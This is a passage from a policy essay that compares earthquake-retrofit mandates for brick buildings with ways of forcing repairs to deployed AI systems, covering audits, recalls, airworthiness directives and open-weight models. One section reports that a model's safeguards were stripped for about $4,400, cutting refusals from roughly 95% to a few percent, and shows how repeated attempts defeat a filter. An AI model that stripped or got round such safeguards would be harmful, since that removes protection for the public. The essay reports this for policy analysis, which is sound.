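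Simpler paperwork for small companies is reasonable, but an applicant wrongly refused by an AI system loses just as much if the system came from a small company. Governments should therefore be more willing to subsidise a small company's tests than to let it skip them. They could cap the payment per test, as California caps its grants per apartment.

### One fix for many deployers

Suppose that 400 public offices use the same scoring model, and the model has a fault. The developer could fix it for $2 million, after which each office would spend $3,000 testing the new version in its own pipeline. The total would be:

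$2,000,000 + 400 × $3,000 = $3.2 million

Or each office could hire a contractor to work around the fault for $20,000:

400 × $20,000 = $8 million

The shared fix saves $17,000 per office, so it becomes cheaper overall when the number of offices exceeds:

$2,000,000 / ($20,000 − $3,000) ≈ 118

The developer may not make the fix, however, because it would pay the $2 million while the offices got the savings. If it charged each of the 400 offices $5,000, each would pay $8,000 including testing, well below the $20,000 for its own fix. But if only 100 offices signed up, the developer would have to charge each $20,000, and with testing each would pay more than for its own fix. The developer may wait for more offices to join while the offices wait to see the price. A regulator with a good inventory could tell the developer how many offices use the model, or order the fix and set a fair charge.

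The result also depends on how similar the pipelines are. If the offices had connected the model so differently that each needed $15,000 of testing, the shared fix would save money only if more than 400 offices used it. The shared fix could also introduce the same new fault in every office, so a few offices should try it first.

Cities have shared design work in a similar way. Los Angeles provides standard plans for soft-story retrofits, and West Hollywood gives owners a list of pre-qualified solutions. An engineer still has to check that a standard design suits the building.

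### What AI-assisted rewriting changes

AI agents are making some old software much cheaper to replace. Suppose five programmers would need a year to rewrite a system of 800,000 lines of code by hand, at $150,000 each, or $750,000 in total. If one programmer supervising AI agents could do the same work in four months, it would cost $50,000 for the programmer and $100,000 for the AI, or $150,000 in total.

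Savings that large would weaken the argument that old systems are too expensive to change, at least for ordinary code. The benefits office could have an agent rewrite the scripts whose author left years ago and add logs and limits at the same time. But rewriting the scripts would not change what the scoring model learned in training.

A rewrite also doesn't show that the new system is safe. If the old script approved payments under the wrong rule, a faithful copy will too, while an unfaithful copy may drop something another program depends on. Tests can catch such differences, but old systems often have few tests, and an agent that misunderstands the old code may write new tests with the same misunderstanding. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to review 800,000 lines. The new version also starts with no record of failure-free use.

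As programming gets cheaper, testing will make up more of the cost of a retrofit. In the example of the 400 offices, suppose that agents cut the cost of the developer's work from $2 million to $200,000. Suppose also that each separate fix had cost $17,000 for programming and $3,000 for testing, and that agents cut the programming to $1,700. The shared fix would now cost $1.4 million and the 400 separate fixes $1.88 million. Testing would account for 86% of the cost of the shared fix, up from 38%. A government with a limited budget for AI retrofits might do best to spend it on test data and staff to check the results.

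## Enforcement and the record of compliance

California cities that ordered owners to strengthen their brick buildings got far more of the work done than cities that only recommended it, according to a 2004 comparison by the California Seismic Safety Commission. The URM Law had let each city choose its own kind of programme.

| Programme | Buildings | Retrofitted | Demolished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
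| Mandatory: owners must strengthen by a set date | 19,123 | 69% | 16% | 85% |
| Voluntary: owners must evaluate the building and state their plans | 1,318 | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| Notification only: the city writes to owners | 1,553 | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Other, such as compulsory warning signs | 2,919 | 13% | 7% | 21% |
| None | 500 | 3% | 20% | 23% |

The commission counted demolition as a success, which is the only reason cities with no programme seem to have done better than cities that wrote letters. Owners in the cities without programmes had demolished 102 buildings and retrofitted 15. Demolishing a building removes its earthquake risk, but these owners probably had ordinary commercial reasons for doing it.

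Owners retrofitted 69% of buildings under mandates, but 19 percentage points of that figure were retrofits to local standards that differed from the state's model code. The rates for retrofits to the model code or an equivalent were 50% under mandates, 14% under voluntary programmes, 6% after letters and 3% with no programme, so the gap is smaller but still large.

Differences between the cities probably explain some of this gap. *Analysis of seismic risk mitigation programmes in overseas jurisdictions* (Filippova, Hopkins and Ingham, 2025), a review for the New Zealand government, found that mandates worked well where the property market already gave owners a reason to retrofit, especially in large cities. Owners in San Francisco, unlike those in a town with empty shops, could expect tenants to pay for a safer building. The programmes also differed in age. Most of the cities did not reply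 to the 2004 survey, so the commission reused their older answers.

Surveys in other years gave the same ranking. In 2000, owners had retrofitted 42% of buildings to the model code under mandates, 11% under voluntary programmes and 6% after letters. By 2006, the totals including demolition were 87%, 24% and 13%. Napa provides better evidence of a mandate's effect because it tried a passive programme first, and most of its retrofits followed the later mandate. Mandates therefore probably have a large effect, though smaller than the 64-point gap between mandatory and voluntary programmes in 2004.

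Mandates did not always lead to retrofits. In 2000 the California Seismic Safety Commission suspected that an unknown number of cities were not enforcing their mandates, because it saw no sign of retrofits there. Four years later, owners had yet to retrofit or demolish 8,000 buildings, about 2,900 of them in cities with mandates.

### Penalties in Berkeley and Oakland

Berkeley was one of the strictest cities. Its 1991 ordinance divided 587 buildings into six classes with different deadlines, and required owners to tell their tenants in writing when they planned to do the work. Owners in hardship could get up to three six-month extensions. The city monitored progress closely and penalised owners who did not comply. By 2006, owners had retrofitted 92% of the buildings and demolished only one. Three buildings were still on the list in January 2025, more than 23 years after the last deadline.

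Oakland required less work, mainly anchoring walls and bracing parapets. The city could fine an owner who missed the deadline $2,000 a month, up to $10,000 per building. If the work cost $50,000 and the owner could borrow at 5%, each year of delay would save $2,500 in interest, so an owner who delayed more than four years would save more than the maximum fine.

But besides fining owners, Oakland could notify the building's lender, insurer and tenants, and revoke its occupancy permit. Three years after the construction deadline, it could order everyone out. Losing all the rent would cost most owners far more than $10,000. By 2006, according to Filippova and colleagues, owners had met the city's basic standard in 69% of 1,612 buildings, met a higher one in 14% and demolished 7%. Buildings that met only the basic standard stayed on the city's list of hazards, so a buyer could see that some risk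 remained.

### Warning signs without a penalty

California also required owners of URM buildings to post a warning sign at the entrance. Until 2004 the law had no penalty and made no agency responsible for enforcing it. Local governments reported signs on only 276 buildings, about 1% of the total.

Few owners posted the required sign, probably because they did not want to tell customers and tenants that the building might be unsafe. The expense cannot explain it, since a sign costs almost nothing. In 2004 the state introduced penalties and allowed civil action against owners, and the California Seismic Safety Commission reported many new signs within months. *Chapter 15.46* of one California city's municipal code allows a fine of $250 if an owner does not post the sign within 15 days of a notice, and another $1,000 after 30 more days.

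The commission had concluded in 2000 that warning signs generally did not persuade owners to retrofit. They may work better alongside a mandate. By 2011 Napa had made ten owners who had not complied with its retrofit order post warnings, and by August 2014 only four buildings remained unstrengthened, though this may have been because of the order rather than the signs.

### Why Palo Alto did better

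Palo Alto did not require retrofits, yet owners strengthened 46% of its 46 URM buildings and demolished 30%. The total of 76% was about three times the 2006 average for voluntary programmes.

The city had considered a mandate for about 250 vulnerable buildings of several types. Owners and businesses objected, and the council rejected the mandate in 1982. A citizens' committee that included engineers and property owners helped design a compromise, which the council adopted in 1986. Owners had to hire an engineer to evaluate the building, file the report with the city and tell occupants that they could read it. Within a year of filing, owners had to say what they intended to do. Because these steps were compulsory, Filippova and colleagues class the programme as "other" rather than voluntary.

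Paxton and colleagues think the public reports were the main reason for Palo Alto's success. Owners advertised their improvements, some tenants helped to pay, and others agreed to move out during the work. The city was also small and affluent, with few unreinforced masonry buildings. Downtown rents were high and few properties were empty, so an owner could expect to recover the cost. The city offered extra floor space to owners who retrofitted, but few used the offer.

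Public reports alone are unlikely to explain the result. Ordinary voluntary programmes also required an evaluation and a public letter about the owner's plans, and they averaged only 24%. Palo Alto's wealth probably explains much of the difference. Its programme also achieved less with larger, newer buildings. By 2014 owners had strengthened or demolished only 10 of the 23 that dated from before August 1976 and held at least 300 people.

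### Seattle's repeal

Seattle's 1973 mandate offered owners no financial help, and the city had repealed it by 1978 because the work was too expensive. When an earthquake struck in 2001, 20 of the 31 buildings that inspectors declared unsafe were unreinforced masonry.

The city then spent years improving its list of these buildings, and settled on a count of 1,154 in 2016. A committee recommended a new mandate the following year, with deadlines of 7 to 13 years. City staff had earlier considered quarterly fines of up to $45,000 for owners who missed the final deadline. But a 2019 study estimated that retrofitting the privately owned buildings would cost $1.28 billion. In 2021 the council asked officials to resume work on a mandate, but by early 2025 the city did not have one.

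In California, Morro Bay and San Bernardino had repealed their mandates by 2000, and Eureka had given owners more time. A mandate can therefore fail after it passes if owners who cannot pay for the work have enough political support to change the law.

### New Zealand's 2026 reform

New Zealand is a harder case because its new law changed the test for a dangerous building and also reduced what owners must do. Under the 2017 system, engineers compared each building's expected performance in an earthquake with that of a new one. A building that scored below 34% was "earthquake-prone", and its owner had to strengthen or demolish it. The Otago Daily Times' *Shake-up of quake strengthening laws* reported in 2025 that more than 8,000 buildings were earthquake-prone and nearly 6,000 of them still needed work or demolition.

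Parliament unanimously passed the reform on 18 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026). The New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Only unreinforced masonry and certain multi-storey concrete buildings, in areas of medium or high earthquake hazard, can be classed as earthquake-prone.
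- Auckland and other parts of the upper North Island leave the system entirely, as do the Chatham Islands.
- Owners of the remaining buildings have to do more targeted work.
- Councils can still add a dangerous building that they missed, if they consult the owner and the ministry agrees.

The new hazard zones take effect the day after the law receives royal assent, and the other changes on 1 July 2027. The government expects about half of the listed buildings to leave the system and says the reform will save NZ$8.2 billion. The "half" may refer only to buildings that still needed work. BRANZ's *A risk-based approach to earthquake-prone buildings* (2025) put the number due for removal under the original proposal at about 2,900, which is roughly half of the 6,000 that still needed work but little more than a third of the full 8,000.

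Supporters see the reform as bringing the rules closer to real risk. The Science Media Centre's *Quake-prone buildings redefined* (2025) collected researchers' reactions when the government announced the proposal. Santiago Pujol, a civil engineer, said the old rules had led to inaction because they were convoluted and demanded more than owners could afford. Megan Boston, another engineer, said they had covered many buildings that posed little real risk to life, and that some owners had needlessly abandoned or demolished historic ones. Local councils expected the new rules to lead to more retrofits, according to LGNZ's *Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026).

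Others see at least part of the reform as a retreat. John Tookey, who studies construction, said the government had changed the requirements to reduce what it would be expected to spend on public buildings, but he thought it sensible to concentrate on loose masonry and busy areas. Pujol also warned that a building's defects do not disappear when the law stops requiring repairs.

The New Zealand Society for Earthquake Engineering (NZSEE) supported most of the bill but objected to leaving out Auckland, which has about 34% of the country's people. NZSEE's *Submission on the Building (Earthquake-prone Buildings) Amendment Bill* (2026) argued that the city's many vulnerable and crowded buildings offset its lower earthquake hazard. The society also feared that owners in places such as Dunedin would delay retrofits in the hope that the government would relax the rules again.

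The society is right that total risk depends on how many people are exposed. Suppose strong shaking is a tenth as likely in one city as in another, but ten times as many people use similar weak buildings in the first city. The expected number of deaths is the same in both. But if each building holds the same number of people, the first city has to retrofit ten times as many buildings to prevent those deaths, so each retrofit prevents a tenth as many. This supports exempting most Auckland buildings while still requiring work on the most dangerous ones. NZSEE suggested securing parapets and facades on busy streets such as Queen Street and checking large buildings for defects that could make them collapse.

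The government has not given the public enough information to weigh the new policy's savings against its effect on safety. The NZ$8.2 billion estimate covers savings to owners and the economy, but RNZ (2025) found that neither the Cabinet paper on the policy nor the official impact statement estimated how many lives the policy would save. On the evidence so far, the new test is a reasonable correction for low-risk buildings, but the complete exemption for Auckland goes too far.

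### Liability before the deadline

An owner can be liable for deaths even if the retrofit deadline has not passed. In December 2003, an earthquake brought down part of a 111-year-old building in Paso Robles, California, killing two women who worked in a clothing shop there. The building had no earthquake reinforcement, and the main owner had failed to post the warning sign. A jury found the owners negligent and awarded the families $1.2 million and $600,000, according to New Times, a local newspaper.

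The owner appealed, arguing that the city had given her until 2018 to retrofit. Courthouse News' *Building Owners Liable for Deaths After Quake* gives the deadline as 2016, but both dates were years away. CalCoastNews' *Court rules building owners liable for earthquake deaths* (2010) reported that the appeal court upheld the verdict. The court accepted that the city had considered owners' interests when it set the deadline, but held that the ordinance's main purpose was public safety. The deadline therefore limited when the city could penalise the owner, but she still had to take reasonable care in the meantime.

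The threat of a lawsuit may still be too weak to make owners retrofit early. Suppose that a retrofit costs $200,000 and the owner can borrow at 5%, so that waiting a year saves $10,000 in interest. If a collapse would cost the owner $1.8 million in damages, retrofitting early saves money only if the yearly chance of such a collapse is greater than:

$10,000 / $1,800,000 = 1 in 180

Insurance would weaken the incentive further unless insurers charged more for dangerous buildings. Lawsuits also come after someone has died, so they work better as an addition to a mandate than as a substitute.

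New Zealand does not have this additional protection. Filippova and colleagues explain that people injured there receive compensation from a public scheme and generally cannot sue for it. An owner whose building leaves the earthquake-prone system therefore has less legal reason to strengthen it than an owner in California.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, regulates software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions, including tools already in use. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

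The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is:

42% / 60% = 0.70

The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a poor result. But that result might help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim. The employer therefore has a reason not to publish it, just as the owner of a brick building has a reason not to post a required warning sign.

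For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If 40 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean 45% compliance, but if 300 did, it would be 6%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth because the city has no register of these tools, whereas California knew how many buildings should have had signs. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no report and an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

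Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who had experience with the audits. They concluded that the law had not produced an effective auditing system, partly because its definitions were unclear and auditors had trouble getting data.

The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The city's telephone helpline sent 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

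The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so fines can add up. But an employer's incentive to comply also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer caught without one would pay $100,000 in fines. Ignoring the law is then cheaper if the chance of being caught is below 20%. If the city finds only 1 violation in 17, or about 6%, the expected fine is less than $6,000.

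Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected candidate may not know that software was involved. The city could instead require employers to register their tools, including those they consider exempt, and could check a random sample each year. Employers could then no longer avoid attention by publishing nothing.

### The federal rule to fix AI or stop using it

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies one year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, the riskiest uses in their inventories. An agency must stop using any AI system that does not comply, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. The rule covers existing systems, so it works much like Oakland's power to empty a building.

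The minimum practices include testing a system before use, assessing its likely effects, monitoring it and training the staff who operate it. Agencies must also provide human oversight, let affected people appeal, and allow users and the public to give feedback. An office with the benefits pipeline would already have an appeals process, but it would probably have to produce most of the test evidence from scratch.

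An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. Some flexibility is necessary, because abruptly stopping a system that pays benefits could do more harm than running it without an assessment. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to keep the system. Waivers would be safer with an expiry date and a repair plan, similar to the conditions California attached to its latest hospital extensions.

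The agencies did not appear ready for the April 2026 deadline. In their 2025 inventories, the entries for most high-impact uses in operation were missing information about risk. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, so it is impossible to tell from the inventories whether most of these systems complied.

Agencies have a reason not to impose a sanction as severe as switching off their own systems, and they can avoid it by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Enforcement therefore also needs an independent check. The Government Accountability Office could compare a sample of systems with their test records, as it compared the tax agency's list of AI with the AI that agency actually had. Publishing the numbers of systems stopped, repaired and waived would then give the federal rule a record comparable to California's.

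### Product liability for software and missing updates

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies from 9 December 2026. It allows a person harmed by a defective product to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It explicitly covers software and AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet.

The previous directive, from 1985, still covers products that went on the market before that date. Under it, a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on the market. This defence suits software less well than it suits a chair, because software can become unsafe when the systems around it change.

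Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot rely on that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the matter was within its control. Suppose that in 2027 a company sells a program for reading chest X-rays. Two years later it learns that the program misses tumours in images from a new scanner, but it does not release a correction. If the error harms a patient, the company cannot escape liability by showing that the program worked properly in 2027.

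The directive does not itself require anyone to release updates, and the company would not be liable for a missing update that it could not supply. A hospital that fails to install an available update may share responsibility. Manufacturers should therefore record when they learned of a fault and when they offered a correction, and hospitals should record when they installed it.

An older product can come under the new rules if someone substantially modifies it after 9 December 2026, because the directive then treats it as a new product. The modification can be a software update or can result from the AI system's continued learning. If another company makes the modification outside the original manufacturer's control, that company can become liable as the manufacturer. Like Article 111 of the AI Act, this rule gives owners of old systems a reason to avoid large changes.

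For newer products, liability for missing updates creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a system that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first goes on the market in June 2027. It counts as an old system under the AI Act, so its provider can avoid the high-risk requirements by leaving the design unchanged. But the liability directive covers it as a new product, and the provider may have to pay if it withholds a correction and a patient is injured.

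The directive also makes a good compliance record more valuable. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, but it will need test results and logs.

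The directive would do little for most people who are wrongly refused by the benefits pipeline. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed payment. Those applicants would still depend on the office's appeals process and on other laws.

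## Where AI systems differ from buildings

A city can serve a retrofit order on a brick building because the building has a fixed address and an owner. An AI model is a file that can be copied and run in thousands of places at once, so the effect of an order depends on who holds the copies.

| How people get the model | Example | Who can change a copy in use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts it | The language model in the benefits pipeline | The developer, for every user at once |
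| A vendor installs it privately | The scoring model, if it runs on the office's own computers | The vendor or the customer, one site at a time |
| Anyone can download it | An open-weight model on a company's own servers | Whoever holds that copy |

A hosted AI model is technically much easier to retrofit than buildings are, and the deadline is much easier to meet. Los Angeles had to get thousands of owners to hire engineers and builders, while a developer that hosts a model can add a filter once.

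Private copies of an AI system tend to diverge. Ferrario and Hatherley note that copies of what seems to be the same system can behave differently at different sites, because the sites have different data or install updates at different times. This weakens any standard that relies on testing one copy on behalf of the rest. A regulator could ask each site to report a hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. Two hospitals with the same hash almost certainly have the same model, whereas no inspector could be that sure that two brick walls are the same. But the hospitals may still feed the model different data.

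### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall downloaded weights. The IANS news agency story *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a business can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. A developer can correct the version on its website, but this doesn't change the copies people already have.

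The best recent evidence on how long it takes to remove open-weight models is a joint report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report, published in November, covers American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and compares them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

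*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported this as a warning that removing the AI models would also take several years. However, the years and billions in the chairmen's foreword refer to hardware such as Huawei's, and the foreword says that replacing AI models can take months.

DoorDash, a food delivery company, gave the committees a more detailed estimate. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, and that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash was under investigation, so it had a reason to play down its dependence, and it employs far more software engineers than the benefits office does. Still, six months is short compared with the three to seven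 years that Los Angeles gave the owners of brick buildings.

Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so searching their invoices would not reveal the models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the committees, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

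The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. This would help people who buy new products, but it would help less with an old product whose maker got the model from a supplier, or renamed it and trained it further several years ago.

Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays an example from the House report involving the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Removing the safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

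Open weights therefore make the inventory and enforcement the hardest parts to carry over. A regulator can still forbid a bank or a public office to use a model that has not met the standard for that use. It doesn't have to reach every copy to do this, and it already knows where these institutions are. This would protect their customers, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who keeps a copy at home. Any safety requirement meant to prevent criminal use has to apply before the developer releases the weights, because a retrofit would come too late.

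### Airworthiness directives

Aviation regulators have long dealt with faults that many identical machines share. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft and thinks others of the same design are likely to have it, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive identifies the affected aircraft, often by serial number, and states what their operators must do and by when. The deadline may be a date or a number of flight hours or landings, since some faults depend on wear.

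Once the time limit in an FAA airworthiness directive has passed, nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. An operator can propose a different way to remove the danger, but the FAA has to approve it. The operator must also record how and when it met each directive. Unlike California's URM Law, which let each city choose its own programme, a directive sets one requirement for every affected aircraft on the US register.

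The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent example. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018, a faulty reading led to a crash off Indonesia that killed 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but the software stayed the same. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

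The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. In November 2020, the agency issued Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, which required operators to revise the flight manual, install new flight control software that compares readings from two sensors, update the cockpit displays, change some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again.

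The first directive reached every operator within days, but it depended on pilots diagnosing a fault correctly in a few seconds while several alarms sounded. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by telling caseworkers to read drafts more carefully when the fault is in the scoring model. Instructions to users are cheap and quick to issue, and may be worth issuing on the first day, but a regulator should not treat them as a substitute for a repair.

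If 400 public offices used the same faulty scoring model, a regulator could copy the FAA's airworthiness directives almost directly. It could order every office using that version to install a corrected one within 60 days, and to stop using the scores for people with irregular incomes until then. But the FAA can issue these directives because it keeps a register of aircraft and approves each design before anyone flies it. An AI regulator usually has neither a register of copies nor an approved design to compare them with. Directives would work best for widely sold systems that customers can't alter much, and poorly for a model that each office has retrained on its own cases.

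### Vehicle recalls

A vehicle recall puts the main duty on the manufacturer. Under US law, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, then notify owners and provide a free remedy for cars up to 15 years old. The law therefore settles who pays, whereas a directive usually leaves the cost to the operator or to its contract with the manufacturer.

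Car owners can ignore a recall letter. Federal law generally doesn't stop them from driving a recalled car or selling it privately, and NHTSA has found that about a quarter of recalled cars still lack the repair after 18 months. Older cars are less likely to be repaired, partly because the manufacturer no longer knows who owns them. The recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal fragments, covered about 67 million inflators in the United States. NHTSA had manufacturers replace the riskiest first, based on the car's age and the local heat and humidity, much as San Francisco prioritized its brick buildings by soil and use.

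Waymo operates its own fleet of driverless taxis, so it has no such problem with owners. It can send a software recall to every car without anyone visiting a garage. All the cars then get the change, but it may still not work. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses after the company said it had updated the software to prevent this.

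A recall does not guarantee that a fix exists. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of the two recalls had no remedy yet. An operator without a fix can still restrict what the system does. Earlier that month, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country after several of its cars entered a construction closure, but its cars kept driving on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). The owner of a brick building could similarly close the top floors, but would lose the rent from them until the work was finished.

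Recalls suit models that a developer hosts, since one company can make the repair and confirm that every user has it. When customers run their own copies, they may never install a correction the vendor supplies, so the regulator also needs something closer to an airworthiness directive. A law could combine the two by requiring the vendor to provide the correction free and the customer to install it or stop using the system.

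### Attackers adapt to defences

An earthquake doesn't look for the weakest wall. If a filter stops 95% of attempts to misuse a model, an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through passes 50% at 14 attempts and 95% at 59. A real attacker could raise these odds by learning from each failure, and a developer could lower them by blocking the account after the first few. A building that would survive 95% of the earthquakes likely to strike it does not face a comparable series of deliberate attempts.

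Attackers' tools improve as well. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release only five months earlier. Soon afterwards, several South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other. Public reports attribute these to an attacker who used an open-source AI hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A security test that a bank had passed in the spring might therefore have been poor evidence of its security by the autumn.

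Attackers adapt to an AI system's defences, which mainly weakens the safety standard. California could promise owners that a strengthened building would stay off the list of hazards for 15 years, because earthquakes don't adapt to the strengthening. A regulator can't sensibly promise this about a defence against attackers. It has to require repeated tests and prompt corrections, so some of the cost is ongoing.

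AI safety standards need to change more often than building standards because attackers adapt, but the difference is smaller than it first seems. Building standards also had to change after the 1994 Northridge earthquake cracked welds in modern steel-framed buildings that engineers had considered among the safest. More importantly, many AI failures involve no attacker. A document reader that misreads crumpled payslips will keep misreading them at about the same rate whatever the office does to the rest of the pipeline, so standards for that kind of failure can stay fixed for longer. Some defences, such as denying the agent's account permission to change bank details, also work well against attackers who adapt.

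A hazard can also grow because a system gets better. Suppose that the benefits agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of its drafts and officials catch 90% of those mistakes. The share that gets through is:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, or 150 a year out of 75,000 applications

A new model then makes serious mistakes in only 0.5% of drafts. The officials see so few that they read less carefully, and catch half:

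0.005 × 0.50 = 0.25%, or about 188 a year

Although the model is four times as accurate, the office makes more wrong decisions. The office might also respond to the better drafts by letting the agent send letters on its own, which would increase the effect of each mistake. By contrast, strengthening a building's walls may attract more tenants, but it doesn't make the next earthquake stronger. The office can guard against these risks by continuing to plant errors in a few drafts and by reviewing the safety case whenever it gives the agent a new permission.

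### Capability growth during a phase-in

When the EU postponed its rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, the models that developers could put into such systems went on improving. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon": the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend held for the length of the postponement, the number of doublings would be:

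16 / 3.6 ≈ 4.4

That would make the time horizon about 22 times as long by the end. By comparison, the ground under Los Angeles was no more dangerous in 1994 than in 1981.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Even a doubling time 10% longer than METR's would allow just over four doublings in 16 months. The time horizons are less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend could also be distorted if the human testers on the harder tasks were stronger, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

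A 22-fold increase is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A longer time horizon on software tasks may also be a poor guide to a company's daily work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the September time horizon estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimate was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that their figures were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would suggest.

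Naam's comparison is a good reason not to plan around the number 22, but growth could also speed up. Another METR report, discussed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A regulator writing a phase-in should expect substantial growth without relying on any particular rate.

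Growth in AI capabilities affects the parts of an old system differently. The scoring model from 2019 will be no more capable in December 2027 than it was in August 2026. The agent might become more capable if the provider replaces its language model, and it would then have permissions chosen for a weaker model. Growth therefore weakens the deadline most for systems that receive new models during the phase-in, and for any system exposed to attackers who can use the new models.

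Even if a system has a later deadline, the law could require a review whenever its provider substitutes a more capable model. Cheap limits on permissions could be due immediately, and the expensive paperwork by the deadline. Better models also make repairs cheaper, as AI-assisted rewriting already has, so a short delay can reduce an owner's costs, but the people affected by the unrepaired system still bear the risk while the owner waits.

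### Retirement instead of repair

Buildings last for generations, but AI developers often replace a model within a year or two. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and withdrew it from its standard API in January 2026. Many models could therefore be retired before a mandate that takes three years to apply reaches them. Retiring a model early may be better than paying to repair it.

The choice depends on how long the part would otherwise stay in use. Suppose that a faulty scoring model costs applicants $12,500 a month, and that a repair would cost $80,000 and take six months. If the office plans to replace the model in ten months anyway, the repair prevents four months of losses:

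4 × $12,500 = $50,000

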